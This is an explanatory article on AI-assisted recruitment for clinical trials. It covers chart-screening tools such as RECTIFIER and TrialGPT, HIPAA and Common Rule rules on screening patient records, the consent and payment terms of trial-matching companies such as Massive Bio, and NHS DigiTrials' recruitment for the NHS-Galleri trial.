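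Unlu said AI could almost halve the time it takes to fill a trial. That will happen only if the hospital still has enough eligible patients to find and enough navigators to call them. RECTIFIER cost about $0.11 per patient in the earlier study, compared with an estimated $34.75 for ordinary screening. But the larger figure is for phase 3 drug trials in general, and a hospital using RECTIFIER still has to pay staff to check its answers.

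### When better matching doesn't fill a trial

TrialGPT, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped to develop, works in the opposite direction, starting with a patient and looking for trials. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (2024) describes how a model turns a note about the patient into search keywords, retrieves trials that match them, and checks the patient against each eligibility criterion. TrialGPT judged individual criteria with 87.3 percent accuracy and cut screening time by 42.6 percent in a user study, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*.

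With the version that Fang and colleagues published in September 2026, clinicians took 58 seconds instead of 130 to judge nine cancer trials for one patient, a 55 percent reduction, and were about as accurate. Those times exclude reading the patient's information, which the San Antonio researchers' 20 minutes included. When a tumor board in Chicago used the new version for six months, the number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21 out of 27. But the doctors recommended only 45 of the 339 trials it suggested. They judged another 282 suitable on paper but not worth pursuing, for example because standard treatment was better. Fang and colleagues did not measure how many patients enrolled.

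Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston did measure enrollment in a much larger experiment and found no clear improvement (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*). They randomly assigned 20,707 patients whose tumors had undergone genetic testing. Software read scan reports daily for signs that a patient's cancer was getting worse and the patient would soon need a new treatment. For two-thirds of the patients, it then emailed their oncologists a list of trials that fit the tumor's genetics. Over 17 months, 2.20 percent of these patients joined a trial, compared with 2.03 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

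The prediction model caught only 52 percent of the scans that led to a new treatment, and 35 percent of its alerts were right. Yet the oncologists who answered a survey mostly agreed that their patient was about to change treatment or already had. *From matching to facilitation*, a commentary on the result, argues that better matching is unlikely to raise enrollment much by itself, because patients face other barriers.

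The two Boston experiments probably had different results partly because of who received the AI system's findings. At Mass General Brigham, the findings went to people whose job was to call patients about the trial, while at Dana-Farber they went to busy oncologists, who may already have known about the trials. But the hospitals also had different patients and trials, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the recipients mattered.

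### Reading 10,000 charts to enroll seven people

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 10,000 charts for a trial, and 100 of the patients qualify. The software has 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, a little better than RECTIFIER's scores. It flags 95 of the 100 and misses five. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 patients who don't qualify, which is 495 people. Staff therefore open 590 charts, and about one flagged patient in six qualifies.

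A query that narrows the charts first makes a great difference, as long as it keeps the right people.

| | Charts the AI reads | Charts staff open | Eligible patients found | Share of opened charts that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No query first | 10,000 | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| Query keeps 1,000 charts, including all 100 eligible patients | 1,000 | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| Query keeps 1,000 charts but loses 20 eligible patients | 1,000 | 122 | 76 | 62% |

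Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. Software that rejected all 10,000 patients would be 99 percent accurate but find no eligible patients. The San Antonio system was 96.7 percent accurate on 149 patients, but only 11 qualified, so rejecting everyone would have been 92.6 percent accurate. The more useful result is that the system found 9 of the 11, while a staff screener found 4. Cleveland Clinic has publicized 96 percent accuracy for the software it tested with the company Dyania Health. That is the partners' own figure, and it is hard to interpret without the share of patients who qualified.

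Reading all 10,000 charts by hand at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, compared with about 200 hours for 590 charts. If the 95 eligible patients enrolled at the same rate as the eligible patients RECTIFIER found, about seven would join.

Whether finding seven participants justifies reading 10,000 charts depends on how it affects the other 9,993 people. For most of them, software reads and rejects the chart, and no person learns anything from it. For another 495, a staff member opens the chart for a trial they can't join. That is an intrusion, but a much smaller one than searching all 10,000 charts manually.

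Cost used to limit how often researchers read records, and a hospital would rarely search 10,000 charts by hand. At $0.11 per patient, researchers could search that many charts for a hundred different trials for about $110,000. Each search produces a new list of patients, and a list of people who qualify for an HIV or addiction trial is sensitive even if nobody on it joins. Hospitals should therefore delete the lists promptly and record who opens them.

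### What the rules allow

A hospital often relies on the part of HIPAA that covers reviews "preparatory to research". The researcher must state that she will use the records only to prepare a study, that she needs them for it, and that she won't remove identifiable information from the hospital. She can say this orally, according to *HIPAA research* (2002), guidance that HHS issued before hospitals had to comply with the Privacy Rule. The review doesn't require committee approval or patients' signatures.

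HHS allows a researcher on the hospital's own staff to use this provision both to find candidates and to contact them. An outside researcher can't use it to contact anyone and needs a partial waiver of authorization, which lets her use records to recruit without patients' signatures, even if everyone who joins must sign later. An IRB or similar privacy board grants the waiver and must find that the risk to privacy is minimal. According to the University of Oregon, this requires, among other things, a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible and written assurance that the researcher won't reuse them. The research must also be impracticable without the waiver.

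HIPAA protects the information, while the Common Rule, a separate federal regulation, protects research subjects and normally requires their informed consent. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB can approve a plan to screen records for eligible people without their consent. For an ordinary waiver of consent, the IRB must find that the research involves minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, but the provision on screening requires neither finding. The change made recruitment simpler, and it also means that IRBs no longer have to consider whether asking patients would be practical before they approve screening.

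Advarra, a company that runs IRBs, says the revised Common Rule doesn't apply to research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to studies without federal funding. That leaves out many drug company trials. The practical result is similar, because the FDA also lets researchers contact people to seek their consent without prior consent, according to a document on HHS's website.

Hospitals can and do set stricter rules about who first contacts patients. UW–Madison lets its own researchers use records to contact patients. Rutgers' *Activities Preparatory to Research* allows this only if the researcher is also the patient's treating physician. The VA's 2007 policy called for an IRB to waive both authorization and consent before contact. *Appendix C* from SACHRP, an advisory committee, asks HHS to clarify that the department's guidance describes what HIPAA permits and is not a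 standard of good practice.

A patient contacted through her own doctor is less likely to wonder how a stranger knows her diagnosis. But this approach depends on the doctor's time and interest, and the Dana-Farber result suggests that these can't be assumed. Some patients also find it hard to refuse a doctor whose care they need.

### When an outside company reads the charts or a drug company pays

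An AI company that screens charts for a hospital usually signs a business associate contract, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT for Healthcare. The VA's 2007 policy described NIH guidance as allowing a hospital's business associates, as well as its staff, to contact patients about research. Under that reading, an unfamiliar company could call a patient about a diagnosis she had discussed only with her doctor, even if no IRB had granted a specific waiver.

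HHS included the ban on removing information from the hospital in the original Privacy Rule of December 2000, when researchers mostly came to the hospital to read charts. If a company reads the charts on its own cloud servers, it is unclear whether the information has left the hospital. A cautious hospital would get a partial waiver, and a committee would then also review the company's plans for the data. Another option is to run the model in-house, as the San Antonio team did. They replaced TrialGPT's commercial model with a smaller, freely available one on the university's own computers, and no patient data left the institution.

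The company also has a reason to keep what it learns about patients, because someone who doesn't fit today's trial may fit another customer's trial next year. A waiver's ban on reuse should prevent this. Without a waiver, the limits on reuse depend mainly on the contract.

A drug company that pays for a trial is an outsider under HIPAA. The hospital can tell it that 95 patients seem to qualify, but generally can't supply their names unless the patients sign an authorization or a review board grants a waiver. In WCG's *Can you use patient Electronic Health Records to identify and recruit subjects?*, a drug company chief executive asked whether a company could search its health records database and then recruit people by phone, email or text. WCG, which runs institutional review boards, assumed in its answer that the company was a covered entity. Most drug companies are not, so they have to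 rely on hospitals or on services that patients join themselves.

Sponsors commonly pay the hospital for each participant. This doesn't usually change which rule applies, but it gives the hospital an incentive to search more charts and make more calls. HIPAA bans unauthorized sales of records but lets a hospital charge for the cost of preparing them for research. The Common Rule does not list sponsors' payments to hospitals among the information a consent form must include, but hospitals should disclose them anyway, preferably in the first call.

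### Whether to ask patients first

The best argument against asking patients' permission before reading their records is that it's impractical. In the example above, the hospital would have to contact 10,000 people to find 95, and 9,900 of them couldn't join the trial. As with consent in the European system, those who replied would be unlikely to represent the rest. A call lets patients choose whether to join a trial, which they can't do if nobody contacts them. For someone whose cancer has stopped responding to treatment, that choice can matter more than the privacy of her records.

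However, patients gave their doctors this information in order to get care. A recruitment call can reveal a diagnosis to whoever answers the phone. The patient may also first learn of the diagnosis from the call, because a doctor can write "heart failure" in a chart without saying those words to the patient. By the time patients can decline the trial, their records have already been searched and either problem may have occurred.

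Patients' views on sharing their records seem to depend largely on trust. Damschroder and colleagues (2007), in *Patients, Privacy and Trust*, brought together 217 patients from four VA facilities to question experts and discuss researchers' use of medical records. The patients were generally willing to share their records for research but wanted more control over how researchers used them. Those who trusted VA researchers less wanted stricter consent. The study is nearly 20 years old, and the participants were not considering AI or a phone call about a particular trial. Still, its findings are a reason not to treat people's willingness to help research as agreement to any search of their records.

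Hospitals could respect both wishes by asking each patient once, at registration or in the portal, whether researchers may search her chart and contact her about trials. An opt-out would keep most people in the search, and the database query could exclude the others before a model read any charts. The Common Rule does not guarantee patients this choice. If a patient has refused "broad consent", a general permission for future research on her records, an IRB can't waive consent for that research. But the rule on screening is not worded as a waiver, so a hospital may still be allowed to read her chart to see whether she qualifies for a trial.

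### Who is missed when records are thin

Sparse records are a serious problem for software that needs written evidence. A patient who has seen the same specialist for ten years has hundreds of notes, while one without insurance may have only three emergency department visits on record. If a trial requires heart failure symptoms and nobody has recorded any, the software will probably reject a patient who has them. If a trial excludes kidney disease and nobody has tested the patient's kidneys, the software may accept her when it shouldn't. Patients with little access to care are therefore both easier to overlook and riskier to enroll without a proper examination.

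Incomplete records also delay decisions about whether patients qualify. Kern, who tested a tool for early-stage cancer trials, notes that hospitals often set aside cases with missing or uncertain data for staff to review by hand. Records can also be wrong. Aggarwal and Bhatt cite a survey of more than 22,000 patients in which 21 percent reported errors in their notes, and 42 percent of those considered the errors serious. An error such as someone else's diagnosis in a patient's chart could exclude her from a trial without her knowing.

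Mass General Brigham compared the race, gender and ethnicity of the patients enrolled through each method and found no significant differences, but with 54 people the comparison could detect only a very large gap. Both groups came from the same hospital system's records, so the comparison can't show who was missing from them. At Dana-Farber, 86 percent of the patients were White, and all had already had genetic testing at a major cancer center. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that developers have built and tested several of the leading tools mainly on records in English.

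One improvement is to make "not recorded" a separate answer. TrialGPT's new version lists missing information separately from reasons for rejection, so staff can tell a missing test result from a failed criterion. Someone then has to order the test or call the patient, which uses up some of the time the software saved. Hospitals under pressure to fill a trial will be tempted to call the patients with complete charts first.

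## Recruiting trial participants from outside their hospital: trial-matching companies and NHS DigiTrials

Software like RECTIFIER mostly helps patients join trials that their own hospital runs. Many people get their care at clinics that run few trials or none, so they need another way to hear about trials elsewhere. In the United States, companies search for trials for patients who give them their medical records, and drug companies typically pay for this. In England, a public service called NHS DigiTrials searches national records and sends the invitations itself, so researchers learn a person's name only if that person responds.

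### Massive Bio, from an ad to a first dose

Massive Bio is a New York company that matches cancer patients to trials. In a questionnaire for drug companies, Massive Bio (2023) described what happens when a patient calls after seeing one of its ads. An employee checks the patient's diagnosis, asks them to sign a consent form, and collects records from them and their doctors. Staff remove the patient's identifiers, and software compares the record with the cancer trials recruiting on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry. A nurse goes through the results with the patient. If the patient picks a trial, the company checks their insurance, arranges travel, forwards their records with their consent and schedules the first visit.

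The practical help may matter more than the search. Massive Bio told drug companies that without it, doctors' ability to refer these patients to distant trial sites is "close to zero". The company has an interest in saying so, but its claim is consistent with the Dana-Farber experiment, in which emailing oncologists about trials did not clearly raise enrollment.

In April 2026, Massive Bio announced that it was working with OpenAI to make trial criteria readable by software. A criterion such as "no chemotherapy in the past four weeks" becomes a treatment, a time limit and an instruction to exclude, which a program can check against thousands of patients. This part uses trial documents rather than patients' records, so it carries little privacy risk. But the project also includes prescreening patients, free of charge in some regions, and Massive Bio did not say in the announcement whether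 OpenAI's models read those patients' records. In a later release about becoming an OpenAI Select Partner, Massive Bio said that people review the prescreening and that its technology does not decide final eligibility.

### What patients sign

By signing Massive Bio's *HIPAA and Informed Consent Forms* (2024), the Nebraska patient releases her entire medical record, including any mental health, HIV, addiction and genetic information. Massive Bio asks hospitals for the records for "continuity of care", although it states in the same document that it is not a health care provider. Her signature makes these requests very different from GuardDog's, but a records clerk who read "continuity of care" would not guess that the company may sell data derived from her chart.

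Massive Bio's documents are also inconsistent. In the consent form, the patient allows the company's vendors and partners, including pharmaceutical and data companies, to receive identifiable information about her. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company promises not to give identifiable patient information to drug companies that sponsor trials. The policy is newer, but under its terms it does not replace a signed authorization. The company may be keeping its promise, but the form she signed permits more sharing. The form also allows the company to keep her record for up to 50 years, while the policy generally sets a limit of ten years after her last activity.

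Even if the search finds no trial, Massive Bio may keep her de-identified data indefinitely and share it with drug manufacturers and others, or lease or sell it to them. She can withdraw in writing, and the company says it will act within 30 days and ask its partners to remove what they received. It can't undo past uses of the data.

Massive Bio also sells a product that connects patient prescreening with drug sales. On its *Synergy AI Platform* page, the company offers to use clinical data from patients it prescreens to identify physicians and notify drug companies' "commercial teams". If the Nebraska patient asked about a trial, her inquiry could therefore lead to a sales visit to her oncologist. The representative wouldn't need her name, but in a small clinic the oncologist might work out who had prompted the visit.

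Areti Health, which recruits for trials in many diseases, retrieves records through TEFCA's individual access services. If the patient with the A1c of 8.1 percent uses it to look for a diabetes trial, she releases her entire record for the past ten years under Areti's *TEFCA Privacy and Security Notice* (2026) and the attached authorization. The company also promises in the notice to collect only the minimum necessary, which is hard to reconcile with taking an entire record. But a trial may exclude people for something that happened long ago, such as her pancreatitis nine years earlier, and Areti warns that withholding records could lead to a wrong answer about her eligibility.

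Areti's terms are better for patients than Massive Bio's in several ways. Areti keeps identifiable records obtained through TEFCA for at most 24 months, unless the patient asks for longer or the law requires it. Patients can revoke their consent online with immediate effect and delete their clinical records, though not entries in audit logs. The company says it does not intend to sell identifiable data and would ask patients before doing so. TEFCA's rules, which require a notice and a separate consent to sale, probably explain some of these protections.

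*How does Areti Health achieve 10x faster, 7x cheaper clinical trial recruitment* (Jacobsen, 2025) reports that Areti also prescreens under HIPAA's "preparatory to research" provision, which does not require patients' permission. TechBullion's *From Months to Weeks*, a promotional article, credits the company with access to more than 250 million records. That figure describes the reach of its connections, not the number of people who signed its form.

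The third company, xCures, often operates under other organizations' brands. CMS's *xCures* (2026) describes software that client organizations can offer as their own. Patients prove their identity through the company CLEAR, consent, and have their records fetched through TEFCA. Pennic's *xCures Launches Operational IAS Solution with Epic, CLEAR, and Kno2* (2025) reports that the requests travel through Kno2, one of TEFCA's approved networks. Getting one chart might therefore involve four organizations, and the patient might recognize only the one whose brand is on the screen.

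xCures is unusually frank about what it gets in return. "Cancer patients pay with their data," according to *xCures*, the company's listing on a marketplace for research services. Its registry of cancer records runs under a protocol approved by an institutional review board. Chitale (2024), in *Kidney Cancer Association Enters Strategic Partnership with xCures*, describes a similar arrangement in which patients of a charity consent to have xCures gather and de-identify their records for researchers. Patients in these programs at least know that research is the purpose. The research exemption in S. 3097 would probably cover the xCures registry.

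### When the trial's sponsor pays

Massive Bio charges patients nothing, so poor patients can use the service. According to its 2023 questionnaire, about two-thirds of its contracts with drug companies include payment for performance, and it bills the enrollment fee once a patient has joined the trial and received the first dose. The company therefore gains nothing by sending a trial people who don't qualify.

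It also gives the company a reason to prefer some trials over others. Massive Bio (2026) reported that in a study of 3,804 cancer patients, its system matched people four times faster than conventional methods and produced more than 17,000 matches. That is between four and five per patient, so someone has to decide which ones to pursue.

Suppose the Nebraska patient matches two trials. The nearer one has an 80 percent chance of accepting her, but its sponsor has no contract with the company. The other is 300 miles away and has a 30 percent chance of accepting her, and its sponsor pays the company a hypothetical $10,000 per enrolled patient. The company would earn $3,000 on average from helping her apply to the distant trial, and nothing from helping her apply to the nearer one or telling her that standard treatment might suit her better.

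Massive Bio told drug companies that it ranks results by location, cancer type and biomarker (a measurable feature of the tumor) and avoids influencing patients' decisions. That is a sensible rule, but money can affect recruitment before and after the ranking. The company aims its ads at areas around paying sponsors' trial sites, and a busy nurse may spend longer on calls about a paying sponsor's trial. Massive Bio also offered to create Facebook groups for patients with particular biomarkers, and told sponsors that a group "will not be linked to Massive Bio". People who joined one would have no way of knowing that a paid recruiter had set it up.

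An older MedCity News article describes two other services. EmergingMed refused money from drug companies and relied on partnerships with nonprofits and other institutions, while Corengi, a diabetes service, let trial sponsors pay. *An Overview of Cancer Clinical Trial Matching Services*, from the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN, found that services' goals ranged from showing patients the breadth of available trials to helping them enroll. Patients can't easily tell from a website which kind of service they have found. Applied Clinical Trials' *Are Clinical Trial Matching Services Truly Patient Centric?* argues that patients need to know whether a service is unbiased.

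Disclosing sponsor payments would help if the disclosure appeared alongside the matching results instead of in a privacy policy. A company could mark every trial whose sponsor pays it, explain when it earns the fee, and say whether it gives the same help with trials whose sponsors don't pay. The Nebraska patient could then ask why her nurse kept returning to the trial 300 miles away. Disclosure would not reveal trials that the company had left off the list. An auditor could check for these by submitting the same invented patient before and after a sponsor signed a contract and comparing the results.

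In the US, the HHS inspector general asked in June for views on when sponsors may pay trial participants without breaking anti-kickback rules, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026). The office raised the risk that a company paying participants could steer them to its other products. The questions the law firm describes concern payments to participants, but fees to the company that found them raise much the same worry.

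### ConcertAI and the patient's own clinic

When a cancer clinic joins ConcertAI's CancerLinQ network, the company's software reads its patients' records without the patients having to sign up. According to *ConcertAI Expands CancerLinQ Suite with AI-Driven Trial Matching* (Pennic, 2026), the network holds more than 13 million patient records from over 900 sites, and the software now processes them weekly instead of monthly or quarterly. It shows clinicians trials for which a patient has at least a 90 percent likelihood of being eligible.

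This avoids several problems with matching companies. A clinician who knows the patient makes the first contact and can tell her if a trial is a bad idea. The search also includes patients who have never heard of trial matching. But the patient loses the choice she had with Massive Bio, because the clinic decides whether to share her chart, generally under the same research and contractor rules that apply to RECTIFIER. The network also helps her only if her doctor acts on what it finds and, when the clinic doesn't run the trial, is willing to send her elsewhere.

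ConcertAI says the software screens eligible patients 3.3 times faster than manual methods and supports an enrollment increase of "up to" 50 percent. The screening figure is plausible given the results at Mass General Brigham. The enrollment figure is a best case, and a clinic considering the software would want to know the average.

### How NHS DigiTrials sends an invitation

DigiTrials starts with a trial and looks for people, the reverse of commercial matching. According to NHS England's *NHS DigiTrials Recruitment Service*, researchers supply their criteria, and NHS England, as data controller, searches and links data it already holds. It then contacts the people it finds, by letter or text message in the studies described in HTN's *NHS DigiTrials initiative to recruit 150,000 volunteers for research* (2024). People who are interested reply to the trial and decide whether to give the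 researchers their details.

The search uses confidential information for something other than care, so the NHS needs a legal basis for it. NHS England's *Expression of interest*, a page for researchers, sets out the steps:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Section 251 support, which sets aside the duty of confidentiality, and approval from a research ethics committee | Varies |
| Data sharing agreement | 6 to 8 weeks after those approvals |
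| Review by the Advisory Group for Data and approval by NHS England | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Wait before the invitations go out | 4 weeks after the agreement is signed |

If the last three steps run one after another, they take 12 to 15 weeks. Nobody consulted the advisory group about Foresight, a model trained on 57 million records, so a letter inviting people to a trial gets more scrutiny than Foresight did.

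NHS England uses the final four weeks to let people opt out of the particular study. The national data opt-out should usually keep people out of the search too, because the service relies on section 251. The study-specific opt-out is a good idea, but most people will first hear of a study when its letter arrives, so few will use those four weeks unless the NHS publicizes each study well beforehand.

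By August 2025, DigiTrials had sent more than 32 million invitations for over 72 studies, and more than 1.6 million people had agreed to take part, according to NHS England's *NHS DigiTrials* (2025). That is about 20 invitations for each person who agreed.

### Who joined the NHS-Galleri trial

The service's best-known success is NHS-Galleri, a trial of a blood test from the American company GRAIL that looks for signs of about 50 types of cancer. The trial needed 140,000 volunteers. In *We're transforming clinical trial recruitment* (Rees), the service's operations manager recalls that recruitment through DigiTrials was still at an early stage when the request came.

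The trial invited about 1.5 million people and enrolled 142,924 in ten and a half months, 98 percent of them through central health service lists. Brentnall (2023) presented the algorithm that chose whom to invite. It was meant to correct for unequal access to research and for the "healthy volunteer" effect, in which people who join studies tend to be healthier than the rest of the population.

Response rates varied enormously, as the number of invitations needed to enroll one person shows.

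| Group | Invitations per person enrolled |
|---|---|
| Everyone | About 10 |
| Least deprived areas | 4.6 |
| People of mixed ethnicity | 8.1 |
| Most deprived areas | 21.5 |
| Asian people | 28.2 |
| Black people | 32.8 |

The correction worked for poverty but not for ethnicity. People in the two most deprived groups of areas made up 42.3 percent of participants, compared with 35.3 percent of the English population aged 50 to 77. Given how seldom they responded, the trial must have sent them far more letters. Black people made up 1.4 percent of participants but 2.8 percent of the population, and Asian people made up 3.3 percent of participants but 5.3 percent of the population. NHS staff acknowledged the failure on ethnicity in NHS England's *Recruitment success puts spotlight on what we can do better*. HTN's *140,000 people join cancer screening trial through NHS DigiTrials service* (2022)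 reports that the organizers had also worked with some GP practices to invite their ethnic minority patients, and had distributed leaflets in community settings such as places of worship.

Sending more letters might have closed some of the gap. Doubling the number of Black participants would have meant enrolling about 2,000 more people. At 32.8 letters per participant, that is roughly 66,000 invitations, or 4 percent of the total. This assumes that enough uninvited Black people lived near a trial clinic and would have responded at the same rate, which is uncertain. More letters also wouldn't have addressed the reasons so many people didn't reply.

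NHS-Galleri was easy to recruit for through a national search because it recruited older adults in general, and every record includes age. A trial for lung cancer patients with a particular mutation who have already tried two drugs would be much harder to fill this way. Its invitation would also reveal a diagnosis to whoever opened the letter.

### Refusing, and getting in

The arrangements differ most in what happens to someone who decides against a trial.

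| | Who reads the record | Who makes first contact | If she doesn't join a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive Bio | The company, with her signature | Usually the patient, after an ad or a referral | It generally keeps her record for ten years, and de-identified data indefinitely |
| Areti, through TEFCA | The company, with her signature | The patient, if she signs up herself | It deletes her record within 24 months, with some exceptions |
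| ConcertAI | The company's software, under the clinic's contract | Her clinician | The contract governs the company's copy |
| NHS DigiTrials | NHS England, without asking her | NHS England | Researchers don't get her name, and the NHS keeps what it already had |

DigiTrials works best for people who decline, even though it asks for the least permission beforehand. Someone who throws the letter away is only counted in the response statistics that researchers receive. A patient who signs Massive Bio's form has made a real choice, but if no trial suits her, she has shared her whole chart and received only a list of trials she can't join.

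Matching companies can widen access to trials by reaching people whose doctors would never have mentioned one, and paying for or arranging travel can decide whether someone takes part. But the patient must find the company, trust it and be well enough to deal with the paperwork. Massive Bio told sponsors that it devotes at least 15 percent of its enrollment effort to diverse patients, including African American and Hispanic people. That minimum is below those two groups' combined share of the US population, which is about a third, and it measures effort rather than the number of patients enrolled.

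The United States has no national record to search, although Medicare's billing claims come close for older people. In August 2026, CMS published a voluntary pledge to use claims to find patients who might qualify for trials. Under CMS's *Additional Use Case* (2026), those findings go to the patients' treating doctors, "never directly to patients". Early adopters include Epic, HealthEx and Massive Bio. The rule spares people an unexpected letter about their illness, but patients will hear about matches found in their claims only if their doctors have the time and inclination to tell them. The companies also pledged to build trial matching into apps and EHR software, so patients could look for trials themselves.
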